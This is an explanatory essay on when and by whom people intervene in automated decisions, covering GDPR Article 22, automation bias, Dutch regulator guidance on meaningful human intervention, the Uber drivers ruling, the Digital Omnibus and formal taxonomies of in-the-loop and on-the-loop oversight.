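# Human intervention in automated decisions: whether its timing and the person who intervenes change the outcome

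## Where a person can enter an automated decision, and who that person can be

Automated decisions are decisions about people that a computer system makes, or largely prepares, by applying rules or a statistical model to data about them. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, and tax offices use them to select returns for closer checking. Because the systems make mistakes, lawmakers and organisations often require a human somewhere in the process. That requirement leaves open when the person steps in and who the person is. Both may affect which laws apply, whether a decision is valid and who is liable for it. They may also affect whether the person changes the outcome, and whether the change is an improvement.

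A person who intervenes in an automated decision is usually called a "human in the loop", but people use the term loosely. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, apply it to any design that builds human oversight or intervention into an automated system "at strategic points". The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), a German research institute, uses the term more broadly in *AI under supervision* (2024), including both people who clean training data and doctors who use an AI system for a first assessment of an X-ray. These people do very different jobs, perhaps years apart, so it helps to consider the process in stages.

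### Four points of entry

Take a self-employed electrician who applies online for a loan to buy a van. The bank's model turns her income, debts and payment history into an output, here an estimate of the chance that she will fail to repay. The estimate comes out at 12%. The bank refuses everyone above 10%, so she receives a refusal. (The case and its figures are invented.)

People can first intervene months before the electrician applies, when the bank sets its rules and trains its model. A risk manager, who never sees her file, decides which data the model may use, what counts as a failure to repay and where to set the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 10% to 13% would give loans to the electrician and every other applicant in that range.

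The second opportunity comes after she applies and before the model produces a score. A bank employee might notice that the form has one month's takings in the box for yearly income, or ask for her tax returns. The employee might also take the case out of the automated process because the model was trained on data from very few self-employed borrowers. This is also the last time anyone can write down an independent judgment of the case, since no score exists yet.

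After a system has produced a loan refusal but before it takes effect, a loan officer can still approve the application, ask for more documents or refer the file to someone more senior. If the refusal needs the officer's signature, the officer is a human in the loop in the strict sense, because the process cannot produce a decision without them. If the refusal goes out automatically unless someone stops it, the officer is only "on the loop".

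The fourth point comes after the refusal has taken effect, usually when the applicant complains. A complaints handler or an ombudsman may well find that the bank was wrong. By then another buyer may have the van, or the electrician may have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate, so a ruling in her favour is worth less to her than it would have been a week earlier. Complaints also rarely reveal wrong approvals, because the applicants who received them have little reason to complain.

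An intervention that comes late in one case can come early for the next. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, separates real-time oversight, in which someone halts, modifies or overrides a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies aggregate results and retrains or redesigns the system. It adds a compliance layer, whose staff enforce regulations and contracts. If forty electricians complain and the bank changes its model, the change may not help them, but it will apply to the next applicant.

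### The people who can step in

At the bank, the first people who can intervene are the developers who design and build the model and the managers who choose its purpose and thresholds. The case officer handles individual files. A supervisor or second reviewer checks the officer's work or takes the cases that the officer passes up. A domain expert brings knowledge that the others lack, which here might be how to read a sole trader's accounts. Bodies outside the bank, such as an ombudsman or a court, hear appeals.

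Job titles alone are a poor guide to what these people can do. According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. Often one person has the understanding and another has the control. A developer can alter every future score but does not know that this applicant has a signed contract for a year's work, while the officer may know about the contract but have no authority to depart from the score. Wagner and colleagues examine this gap more concretely by asking which options, what data and how much time the person has, and what liability follows from the choice.

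In lending, outsiders can seldom find out where a person enters the decision or who that person is. HIIG studied credit granting as its first case and found it hard to get detailed information on human involvement, because lenders treat their processes and criteria as business secrets. A refused applicant may therefore not know whether anyone read her file.

Role and timing also tend to be correlated, since designers nearly always act early and appeal bodies nearly always act late. If the two get different results, comparing them doesn't show whether the timing or the person caused the difference. To find out, a study would have to vary one while holding the other fixed.

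### Article 22 of the GDPR

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, a person's rights over a decision can depend on whether a human took part in making it. Article 22(1) gives a "data subject", the person whose data an organisation processes, "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing", which includes profiling. The right applies only where the decision "produces legal effects concerning him or her or similarly significantly affects him or her".

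Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists three exceptions in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. If an organisation relies on consent or contract, Article 22(3) requires it to take "suitable measures to safeguard the data subject's rights and freedoms and legitimate interests". These must include at least "the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller" (the organisation responsible for the processing, here the bank) and the applicant's right "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision".

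In the electrician's case, these paragraphs allow a person to enter at two different moments. Under Article 22(1), if a loan officer took a real part in reaching the decision, it is not "solely" automated and the article's restrictions do not apply. Article 22(3) applies when the bank has lawfully left people out, and it lets her request a person's intervention once there is a decision to contest. The bank provides that person, and the paragraph sets no rank, qualification or deadline.

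The rule derives from a French law, *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978*, which barred governmental and private decisions that appraised human conduct "solely" on the basis of an automatically processed profile. For court decisions, the act omitted "solely", so a judge could not use such a profile even as an aid. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (2020), by the legal scholar Christian Djeffal, traces how the rule developed from that act. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the "solely" version to every member state, with exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. The directive's example of a safeguard was letting the person affected put their point of view, and the GDPR later added an express reference to human intervention.

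It is harder to say how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Lawyers speak of meaningful human involvement, and Djeffal reports that commentators have proposed tests such as the person's competence and actual influence, which would rule out a purely formal signature. In 2014 the European Parliament wanted to go further and cover profiling measures based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text left out "predominantly". A machine may therefore do most of the work without bringing the decision under Article 22, provided that the human contribution is real.

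Legal and practical effect can therefore come apart. Suppose an officer studies the electrician's file with care and agrees with the refusal. The officer's work may have taken the decision out of Article 22, yet she still has no loan. Now suppose that the risk manager moves the cut-off and nobody looks at individual files. Hundreds of outcomes change, and every one of those decisions remains solely automated. (If writing the rules counted as taking part in the decision, hardly any decision would be solely automated, since people write the rules or train the model in every such system.)

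Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amending it in the Digital Omnibus, a package that reopens several EU digital laws. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), interviewed by Vorniceanu for *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), objects that a firm could then justify automation by pointing to how it had designed its own service. In March 2026, in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text in the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, that appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure. The Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its position on 21 October. According to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, in *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), negotiations can start only once Parliament has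 adopted its own position, so the existing wording stands for now.

### Automation bias and anchoring

An officer who has the time, the file and the authority to change a wrong output may still leave it in place. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. If the electrician's tax returns are in the file and plainly contradict the income figure behind her score, an officer who signs the refusal anyway may be showing this bias. In a 1992 passage quoted by Djeffal, written while the directive was still a draft, the European Commission warned that a machine's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. HIIG writes that people trust such results too much "in some contexts". That wording seems safer, since a reviewer can also err by rejecting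 a correct output.

Anchoring occurs when seeing a first answer pulls a person's own judgment towards it. This can happen even if the answer doesn't come from a machine or the person has little faith in it. Suppose the officer would have put the electrician's risk at 6% from the file alone. After seeing the model's 12%, the officer thinks it is too high but lowers it only to 11%. The officer still refuses the loan, despite disagreeing with the model, because 11% is above the cut-off.

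If the officer records a judgment before the output appears, that judgment cannot be anchored on the output. Automation bias can still occur if the officer then sees the score and abandons a sound judgment in its favour.

### Counting what a reviewer adds

A reviewer, meaning anyone who examines the output on an individual case, can correct errors and can also introduce them. A little arithmetic puts both on one scale. It is a bookkeeping aid that comes from no study, and its numbers are invented:

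net correct decisions gained = N × r × p × [e × d − (1 − e) × f]

- N is the number of cases.
- e is the machine's error rate.
- r is the share of cases that reach the person.
- d is the share of wrong outputs that the person corrects.
- f is the share of right outputs that the person wrongly changes (harmful overrides).
- p is the share of changes that come in time to count.

If an automated system decides 1,000 loan applications with an error rate of 10%, it produces 100 wrong outputs and 900 right ones. A reviewer sees every case and always acts in time, so r and p are both 1. If this reviewer corrects half of the wrong outputs (d = 0.5) and makes 5% of the right ones wrong (f = 0.05), the bank gains 50 correct decisions and loses 45, for a net gain of 5. With a better reviewer, who corrects 70% of the wrong outputs and makes 3% of the right ones wrong, the bank gains 70 and loses 27,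 for a net gain of 43. If that reviewer sees only 30% of the cases, the net gain falls to about 13.

Harmful overrides matter so much because right outputs are far more common than wrong ones. At a 10% error rate, there are nine right outputs for every wrong one, so a reviewer who corrects half the errors does net damage once f exceeds about 5.6%. The effect of review also depends on the model's error rate. If the model erred only 2% of the time, the better reviewer, with the same skills and all 1,000 cases, would cause a net loss of about 15 correct decisions.

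Timing mainly affects r, d and p. A check before every refusal reaches more cases than a complaints procedure, and it happens while the van is still for sale. Timing affects d because a person who has already seen the model's output may find its errors harder to correct. The choice of person mainly affects d and f. Someone who can read a sole trader's accounts should catch more of the model's mistakes about sole traders and overturn fewer of its sound refusals. A reviewer who approves every model decision has a d and an f of zero, so even an early review adds nothing.

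Designers instead try to lower the error rate, e, across all N cases. Cutting it from 10% to 5.7% would also gain 43 correct decisions, without any reviewer. Adding the better reviewer after that improvement would gain only about 12 more.

The formula assumes that errors are equally common among reviewed and unreviewed cases, but a sensible bank would try to review the cases where errors are more likely. If it could identify the 30% of applications where the model errs twice as often as average, the better reviewer would gain about 35 decisions instead of 13. Complaints also select cases for review, but whether they pick out the mistaken refusals is an empirical question.

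The formula also weights all errors equally and assumes that someone can identify them. HIIG, writing about credit, asks whether a good decision is one that benefits the individual, the bank or society. An officer who overturns the refusal to give the electrician credit may be correcting an error by the electrician's standard but making one by the bank's.

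## The view that the final human decision is what counts

Suppose the bank starts requiring a loan officer to sign every refusal before it goes out. The officer reads the electrician's file, sees the model's 12%, considers approving her anyway and decides against it. On one view of automated decisions, a human has refused this loan, because the model's output was advice, like an accountant's, that the officer was free to reject.

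In general terms, the view is that a decision is human if a person with authority to decide otherwise considers the case and takes the last step before the decision takes effect, however much work machines did beforehand. Organisations treated decisions this way long before they had computers. An order is still the minister's when civil servants drafted it, and a sentence is still the judge's when other people wrote the reports the judge read. The last step counts because the person who takes it can undo everything that came before. A wrong income figure or a badly trained model does the electrician no harm until the officer signs.

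On this view, a human decision counts only if the person has the power to decide, considers the case and makes the final choice. A loan officer who has no power to approve a loan only delivers a message. An officer who has that power but never opens the file has not made a decision about that applicant. An officer who studies the file but passes it to a system for the final choice has only contributed information.

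### Why a person should take the last step

Someone has to answer for the decision. A loan applicant can question a loan officer, ask for a second look and complain to the officer's employer, and the officer may face consequences for a careless decision. None of this is true of a model. If one person has the final say, the applicant also knows whom to ask.

That person should also be able to give reasons. The electrician learns very little from "Your score was too high." An officer who has thought about the case might tell her that the repayments would exceed what she earns in a quiet month, and she could reply with a signed contract for the winter.

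But people are not always good at giving reasons. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance for organisations from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, notes that human judgment sometimes rests only on a feeling, while an algorithm produces a precise number. It gives the example of an interviewer who judges that a job applicant lacks leadership qualities and then learns that software has given the applicant's cover letter a 9 for leadership. The interviewer may well be right but will find the number easier to defend. A duty to give reasons could therefore push a reviewer towards the machine's output, which is the opposite of what people who hold this view want from it.

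In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a reason for leaving decisions to people even if machines became more accurate. They argue that in a democracy those who judge others should be open to judgment themselves, so that the two sides could in principle change places. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day be tried under the same law, but a machine could not.

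This argument is most convincing in criminal justice, where everyone in the courtroom is subject to the law that the court applies. It is less convincing for bank loans. The loan officer may need a loan one day, but the officer is applying the bank's policy, and the bank will never be in the applicant's position. The argument also supports human decisions only when the person actually judges the case. Someone who signs forty refusals without reading them has not judged the applicants, even if that person could one day be in their position.

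### What the law makes of the last step

Article 22 of the GDPR builds on this view by restricting only decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing. The human step also mattered in a Dutch dispute over tax and benefits administration. Public bodies there use automated risk selection, in which a system picks out the people whose affairs an official should check. In October, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that they could do so without a specific law if they had examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination in advance and reassessed it periodically. The Dutch government, summarising the advice for parliament, gave the other condition, that the person could face consequences only after meaningful human intervention.

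The law can therefore treat the same list of names in two ways. If an inspector studies each flagged tax return before anything happens to the taxpayer, the selection needs no separate law. If the system stops a payment as soon as it flags someone, and the loss is serious enough for Article 22 to apply, the public body must rely on one of that article's exceptions. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has since held the tax authority to these terms. In a letter asking the tax authority for a plan, it repeated the conditions on discrimination and referred to its own guidance on what makes human intervention meaningful.

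EU law does not fully accept this view. According to a summary in the papers of the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, the EU's Court of Justice found in its SCHUFA judgment that decision-making was automated when the outcome depended mainly on a computed probability, even though a human made the final decision.

### What the reviewer must know, examine and be able to change

The main European test comes from guidelines on Article 22 endorsed in 2018 by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. Under these guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer must be competent to judge the case, have the authority to change the result, and consider all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the machine's results without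 influencing the outcome, the decision is still solely automated.

These requirements are brief, and the words "competence" and "relevant" leave a lot to interpretation. In an article on humans in the governance of automated systems, Guillermo Lazcoz and Paul de Hert (2023) wrote that working out what "meaningful" means is complicated but necessary, and found that the few existing court rulings were of little help. To help clarify the term, the Dutch regulator published draft guidance in March 2025 and took comments until 6 April. According to its summary, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), public bodies, companies, trade associations and academics replied, and some proposed further questions for organisations to ask themselves. The regulator announced the finished guidance in July in *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens,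 2025).

In the March draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens expects reviewers to have the skills to make the decision themselves and at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results and from which data. Without that understanding, they would have to redo the whole assessment to judge the output. Few people in medicine and other specialised fields will have both, so the regulator suggests a "team-in-the-loop", in which the subject expert works with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. It considers meaningful intervention generally manageable when the software follows fixed rules. With machine learning, a computer determines the link between input and output, and a reviewer may struggle to find out why a case got a particular result.

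Reviewers must examine more than the machine's own inputs, or at least be free to do so. If they cannot decide whether other information matters, the decision may still count as solely automated. The draft gives some examples. An algorithm flags a huge amount as possible fraud, and a person immediately sees that someone misplaced a comma. Another algorithm draws the wrong conclusion from an empty address field, when the person's address is secret for their own protection. Software rates a warehouse worker who clocked in late as an underperformer, when the worker was at the dentist.

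But more information can cause problems. Too much can overwhelm a reviewer, and the law restricts the use of some sensitive data. A request for further documents can also burden the person who receives it. The regulator is more worried about information without context. A risk score of 0.5 on its own gives a reviewer almost nothing to examine, because it shows neither what produced the score nor how other people scored. A score displayed in red can suggest guilt before the reviewer has read the file.

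A reviewer who is formally allowed to change a decision may still be unable to do so in practice. The regulator describes a manager who sees immediately that an automatic performance warning has been attached to the wrong employee, but who has never been shown how to correct the record. In another of its examples, an intermediary that handles claims for insurers tells its reviewers not to find for policyholders too often. They could overrule the algorithm in any single case, but would break their instructions by doing so every time it was wrong. Screens can also limit what people can decide, for instance by offering only "yes" and "no" where an official used to work out a tailored solution.

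Fear is another obstacle. The regulator warns that reviewers may hesitate to go against an algorithm if they have to answer for wrong decisions. An officer who approves the electrician against the model's advice can be blamed if she fails to repay, but if the officer follows the model and refuses a good customer, probably nobody will find out. On this view, a person makes the final decision so that someone is answerable, yet making that person answerable can give them a reason to agree with the machine. An employer could reduce the problem by checking decisions that follow the model as strictly as those that depart from it, although it would first have to discover which refusals were mistaken.

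### The Uber drivers

A regulator's guidance does not bind courts, so it matters how judges apply these ideas. The best-known European example comes from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which ruled on several cases against ride-hailing companies in 2023. In one, four Uber drivers had lost access to their accounts after the company's systems flagged suspected fraud. They argued that software alone had made the decision that put them out of work.

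For three of the four, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026), a report on the news site netzpolitik.org. Nobody had heard the drivers before the decision, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The European guidelines and the Dutch draft also emphasize what reviewers know and are able to do.

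Hearing the drivers matters because a reviewer who reads only the data that set off a fraud alert will often have no more information than the system had. The driver may be the only person who can explain an odd pattern of trips, just as the warehouse worker is the one who knows about the dentist. If reviewers must consider all relevant information, they may sometimes have to ask the person concerned before the last step.

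It also mattered that Uber had to prove its case, because a driver cannot see how long a reviewer spent on a file or which buttons the reviewer's screen offered. In a related case, six drivers asked Uber for their personal data and for an explanation of how its systems affected matching, pricing and ratings. The court ordered Uber, and the Indian ride-hailing company Ola in a similar case, to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. Without such access, people can hardly tell whether the human who supposedly made a decision about them played any part in it.

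### The proposed change to Article 22

The European Commission's proposed amendment would not change the test for meaningful involvement, but the test would matter less often. EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and that it loosens the test of when automation is "necessary" for a contract. At present, an equally effective human alternative can count against a company that claims necessity. Under the proposal, a company could make that claim even if a person could have taken the same decision.

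The member states have reversed part of this. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, the compromise text restored the prohibition with its limited exemptions but kept the looser reading of necessity in recital 38. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide how courts interpret an EU law. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, has a similar recital. Under the draft, a company with several equally effective automated methods would also be expected to choose the least intrusive.

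The European Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees produced a joint draft report in June that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament was still debating the Digital Omnibus in mid-November, so no change to Article 22 is law yet.

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed rules to the Uber case. They conclude that Uber would have had a stronger case, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contract with the drivers, even if a human could have made the decision. This is an argument by researchers at a trade union institute, and a court could still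 have found that Uber didn't need to automate. But the reasoning seems sound, and it applies to the Council's version too, since recital 38 keeps the looser reading of necessity. A company that may lawfully make a decision without human involvement doesn't need to prove that its reviewers were more than a formality. It would still have to provide a human reviewer if the driver asked for one, but the review would happen after the account had been closed.

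### How much thought makes the last step real

The view depends on the word "considers", but nobody has specified how long a person must spend on a case to have considered it. Two loan officers with the same authority might review the same file and both accept the model's recommendation to refuse the loan, one after twenty minutes and the other after eight seconds. Under this view, the first refusal must count as human and the second as automated, with no defined threshold between them. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledges in its draft that less time makes an intervention less meaningful and that no ideal amount of time exists, because everything depends on the context.

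The answer is easy at the extremes. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Ben Wagner (2019) looked at workers who moderated posts that an algorithm had flagged on a large social network. They were badly paid and typically had a few seconds for each post. He concluded that they seemed to be employed partly to suggest human agency where very little existed. Most loan officers and benefits officials are somewhere between those workers and a judge who takes a week over a ruling.

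Counting overrides can easily mislead as a way to measure how much thought a reviewer gives to decisions. A reviewer who never disagrees with the model looks as if they approve everything automatically, but they may have had no errors to correct. If a model is wrong in 2% of cases, a batch of twenty has about a two-in-three chance of containing no errors, so even a perfect reviewer would usually have nothing to change. Written reasons are no better as proof of thought, because an officer can write them after deciding to agree, or copy them from the last file.

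The Dutch regulator proposes more practical checks. An organisation can mix randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm selected, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone they review is suspect. It can also have reviewers decide some cases without the algorithm. These checks could show whether an officer generally pays attention, but the electrician's complaint is about one refusal, and even an officer with an excellent record may not have been paying attention in that case.

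How much thought the person must give the final decision also depends on how much the algorithm has left open. The regulator compares an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker" with one that sets out various facts about the pupil and leaves the teacher to draw a conclusion. It regards merely checking a finished output as less meaningful, because the decision has essentially been made, although it accepts that a thorough analysis at that point can still count. A teacher who receives the label has to think much harder to reach an independent judgment than one who receives the facts. The steps before the final decision therefore can't be treated as irrelevant, as this view treats them, because they affect how much thought that decision requires.

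## The view that the stage of intervention determines its effect

The bank could give the same loan officer, with the same training and the same file, different roles in the process. It could require the officer's signature on every refusal, send refusals out at five o'clock unless the officer stops them, or have the officer answer questions while the software is still calculating the electrician's risk. People who think that the stage of intervention determines its effect expect these arrangements to produce different results. They would ask how the process connects the officer to the output before asking how skilled the officer is.

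Two recent papers define this idea formally. One classifies the people who intervene by what would have happened without them, and the other uses the theory of computation to describe how much their answers can change the outcome. Both deal mainly with systems already in use, so neither contains much about the people who label data or train a model.

### Gates and switches

Researchers use "human in the loop" for both a worker who labels examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux (2026) separate such cases in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* by asking whether the process could have produced a decision without the person.

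By their definition, a person is in the loop if the process can never produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces an output when nobody outside it intervenes, but the person could prevent, change or override that output or alter the process itself. They call the first role constitutive and compare it to a gate, and they call the second corrective and compare it to a switch.

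Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind when a veto replaces approval, although an influential 2000 ranking of levels of automation places the two only one step apart. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion and then goes ahead. If the loan officer is off sick on Friday, no refusals go out that day if each needs a signature, but they all go out unread if the officer only has a veto.

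An officer who signs everything without reading it is still a gate, because the refusals could not take effect without the signature. Baum and Laux accept this, writing that a mandatory sign-off counts "however routine". By contrast, an officer with a veto who studies a file and lets the refusal stand makes no causal difference to it. They do not consider this review pointless, because the officer would have stopped a faulty refusal.

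If the officer uses the veto, the officer becomes necessary for that outcome, so a used veto and a signature can look alike in a single file. They differ across all the files, because every output needs the signature, which is a gate, while the veto is a switch and is necessary only for the outputs that the officer changes.

Applying the definitions also requires deciding where one process ends and another begins. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms. It picks its own route, which the driver can override, and it brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. The bank's officer could similarly have to confirm each refusal but have no part in approvals, if those go out automatically.

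### Three timings

Baum and Laux divide people on the loop by when they can act. In the synchronous mode, someone monitors the system as it runs and can intervene before an output takes effect. In the asynchronous mode, someone reviews logs every day or every week and corrects how the system behaves in future. In the anticipatory mode, someone sets limits before the system handles the cases, as a driver does by adjusting the sensitivity of the emergency brake.

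Review is synchronous if it happens before the decision goes out, however long that takes. If a bank holds its refusals until a review on Friday, the reviewer can still change each one, so Baum and Laux call this synchronous "with latency". If the bank sends the refusals on Monday and the reviewer reads them on Tuesday, the review is asynchronous, even though it happens sooner.

The definition of anticipatory intervention also has to exclude ordinary design, because every design choice limits what a system will later do. Baum and Laux count a choice as anticipatory only if it concerns a process already in operation, is aimed at a particular setting, and can be revised once people see the results. A risk manager's quarterly decision on whether to change the bank's 10% cut-off would qualify, but a developer's choice that nobody can revisit would be ordinary design.

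They argue that only the synchronous mode, of the three, lets a person on the loop change an individual decision. In the asynchronous mode, the person reviews a decision after it is made and can influence only later ones. In the anticipatory mode, the person intervenes before there is a case to decide and shapes the conditions for all decisions.

This view depends on a narrow sense of changing a decision. A higher cut-off would have given the electrician her loan, so a choice made in advance can decide her case as firmly as a veto. But the risk manager cannot single her out. Her signed contract for a year's work can affect the decision only if someone who knows about it sees her file in time. Someone who knows that the model is too harsh on the self-employed could help far more people by changing the cut-off.

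Complaints handlers do not fit easily into the three modes. Like the asynchronous reviewer, they act after the refusal has taken effect, but they may reverse that refusal. The taxonomy can include them if the complaint is treated as a second process, with its own output and the handler as its gate.

### Oversight under Article 14 and Article 22

Baum and Laux use the term "human oversight" only when people are systematically prepared and well placed to monitor a system consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They admit that it is hard to say how much reduction is substantial. Under this definition, being on the loop is not enough to make someone an overseer. Oversight is always corrective, so a person whose signature the process requires is acting as part of that process when signing, not overseeing it.

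Baum and Laux use this to compare Article 22 of the GDPR with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems. A bank could satisfy the wording of Article 22 by having an officer click "approve" on every refusal. Article 14 would require someone able to notice that the model was going wrong and intervene. They therefore think that Article 14 may protect people better, even though that person need not take part in each decision.

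The argument works better against the wording of Article 22 than against the way authorities apply it. Under the European guidelines and the Uber ruling, an officer who merely clicks would probably not satisfy Article 22 either. Article 22 gives the electrician a right concerning a decision about her, whereas Article 14 sets a requirement for how developers build a system. She will also have to wait for Article 14 to apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the main obligations for high-risk uses such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027.

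In a small bank, the only plausible overseer may be the officer who already signs the refusals. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles but warn that someone who runs a process can lose the distance they need to criticise it. They suggest having an independent person review the overall results, or designing the system to show the officer where their judgments differ from an independent benchmark.

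Baum and Laux's paper contains a further reason to doubt that the stage alone determines the effect. Two people in the same causal position may think in quite different ways. For example, a judge who receives a risk score and a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour through an augmented-reality display are both gates. The judge can weigh the score against their own unaided reasoning, which Baum and Laux call complementary intelligence. The surgeon could not form the same judgment without the display, which they call hybrid intelligence.

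The distinction also applies to people on the loop. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care and can override its priorities. After the clinician has used the system for a long time, their own sense of which patients are in danger has come to follow its predictions. The clinician can still intervene in time but may no longer notice when the system is wrong. A newcomer might notice more of these errors.

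### The person as an oracle

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), Chiodo, Müller and colleagues approach the problem through computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. The field uses the concept of an oracle machine, a program that can consult an outside source. At certain points the program writes a question, *w*, on a special tape. The source, a function *f*, instantly replaces it with an answer, *f(w)*, and the program continues. The program can use the answer but has no access to how the source produced it.

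In their model, the bank's software and procedures are the program, and the loan officer is the oracle. The officer is called an oracle because the developers cannot predict the officer's answers. If they could, they could have programmed the answers in. The answers may be wrong, may differ between morning and evening, and may come from several people. The officer can also write a stop symbol, which halts the program without any output.

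A program may request a person's input and then ignore it, so Chiodo and colleagues count only what they call real queries. The possible courses of the computation form a tree that branches wherever the person could give different answers. A query is real if the tree branches at that point and at least two of the branches lead to different sets of possible outputs. The possibility of stopping the program does not count as an output.

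They illustrate this with a program that tries to guess a whole number *n*, the sum of two unknown whole numbers *m* and *k*. It first asks whether *m* is even. Whatever the answer, *n* could still be any whole number, so this query is not real. It then asks whether *k* is even. The two answers together determine whether *n* is odd or even, so the second query is real. If the program had skipped the first query, the second would not have been real either.

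The same thing can happen with a loan. Suppose, in an example not taken from Chiodo and colleagues, that a program asks the officer three yes-or-no questions and approves the loan if at least two answers are "yes". After the first answer, approval and refusal are both still possible, so by the definition the first query is not real. Yet changing that answer can turn a refusal into an approval. If one answer to a question would rule out approval, such as "yes" to whether the applicant forged a document, the query would be real even if it came first. The number of real queries therefore shows how often an answer rules out an outcome, which is not quite the same as how much influence the person has. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that whether a query is real depends on the whole computation.

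They use real queries to define three set-ups:

- In **trivial monitoring**, the program makes no real queries. The person can let it finish or stop it, but cannot alter what it produces.
- In **endpoint action**, the program makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the output.
- In **involved interaction**, the program makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance.

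Trivial monitoring corresponds to a machine computing a total function, so the input fixes the output no matter who is watching. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a program turns a problem into a single question for the oracle and returns the oracle's answer. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the program can question the oracle repeatedly and use earlier answers to choose later questions.

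Their main example is a program that plans a car journey. In trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, and the program presents one route, which the driver can take or ignore. In endpoint action, it presents several routes, perhaps the fastest, the most fuel-efficient and one with regular filling stations, and the driver chooses. In involved interaction, the driver might begin with "I want to visit my sibling". The program asks when the driver wants to travel, does some computing, asks who else is coming, and so on. It may eventually suggest taking the train because traffic is bad, or travelling on another day closer to the sibling's birthday.

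An interaction can include many questions without being fully involved. If the program always asks the same twenty yes-or-no questions, it could in principle work out a route for every combination of answers and let the driver choose from the list at the end, so Chiodo and colleagues place this arrangement between endpoint action and full involved interaction. The list would have more than a million entries (2²⁰), so a real driver would much prefer the questions. In the journey to the sibling, the program cannot prepare such a list, because each answer affects what it needs to ask next and nobody knows beforehand how many questions there will be.

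Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction. With the same person answering, a program that can ask repeatedly can solve more problems than one that asks once. The person also has more chances to apply their own values and notice a mistake before the program finishes. Each question reveals something about what the program is doing, which breaks one large black box into several smaller ones, although they concede that this makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused a bad result.

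### Two classifications of the same signature

Baum and Laux base their definitions on whether the process waits for the person, while Chiodo and colleagues base theirs on what the person can do to the output. The bank can combine these features in four ways, listed below with their classification under each set of definitions.

| What the bank allows | Causal role | Computational set-up |
|---|---|---|
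| The refusal waits for a signature, and the officer can only sign or withhold it | In the loop | Trivial monitoring |
| The refusal waits for a signature, and the officer can approve the loan instead | In the loop | Endpoint action |
| The refusal goes out unless the officer acts, and the officer can only stop it | On the loop | Trivial monitoring |
| The refusal goes out unless the officer acts, and the officer can approve the loan instead | On the loop | Endpoint action |

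The last column does not show Baum and Laux's distinction between required approval and a veto window, because Chiodo and colleagues treat an uninvited intervention as another query. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish between stopping an output and replacing it, but that difference is missing from the middle column.

Whether the refusal waits for the officer determines what happens to the electrician's application if nobody pays attention to it, and whether the officer can approve the loan determines what the officer can do about it after paying attention. If the officer can only withhold a signature, her application might sit in a queue for weeks because the officer thinks the refusal is wrong but can't grant the loan. A lawmaker who demanded "a human in the loop" with only Baum and Laux's definition in mind could end up with this arrangement.

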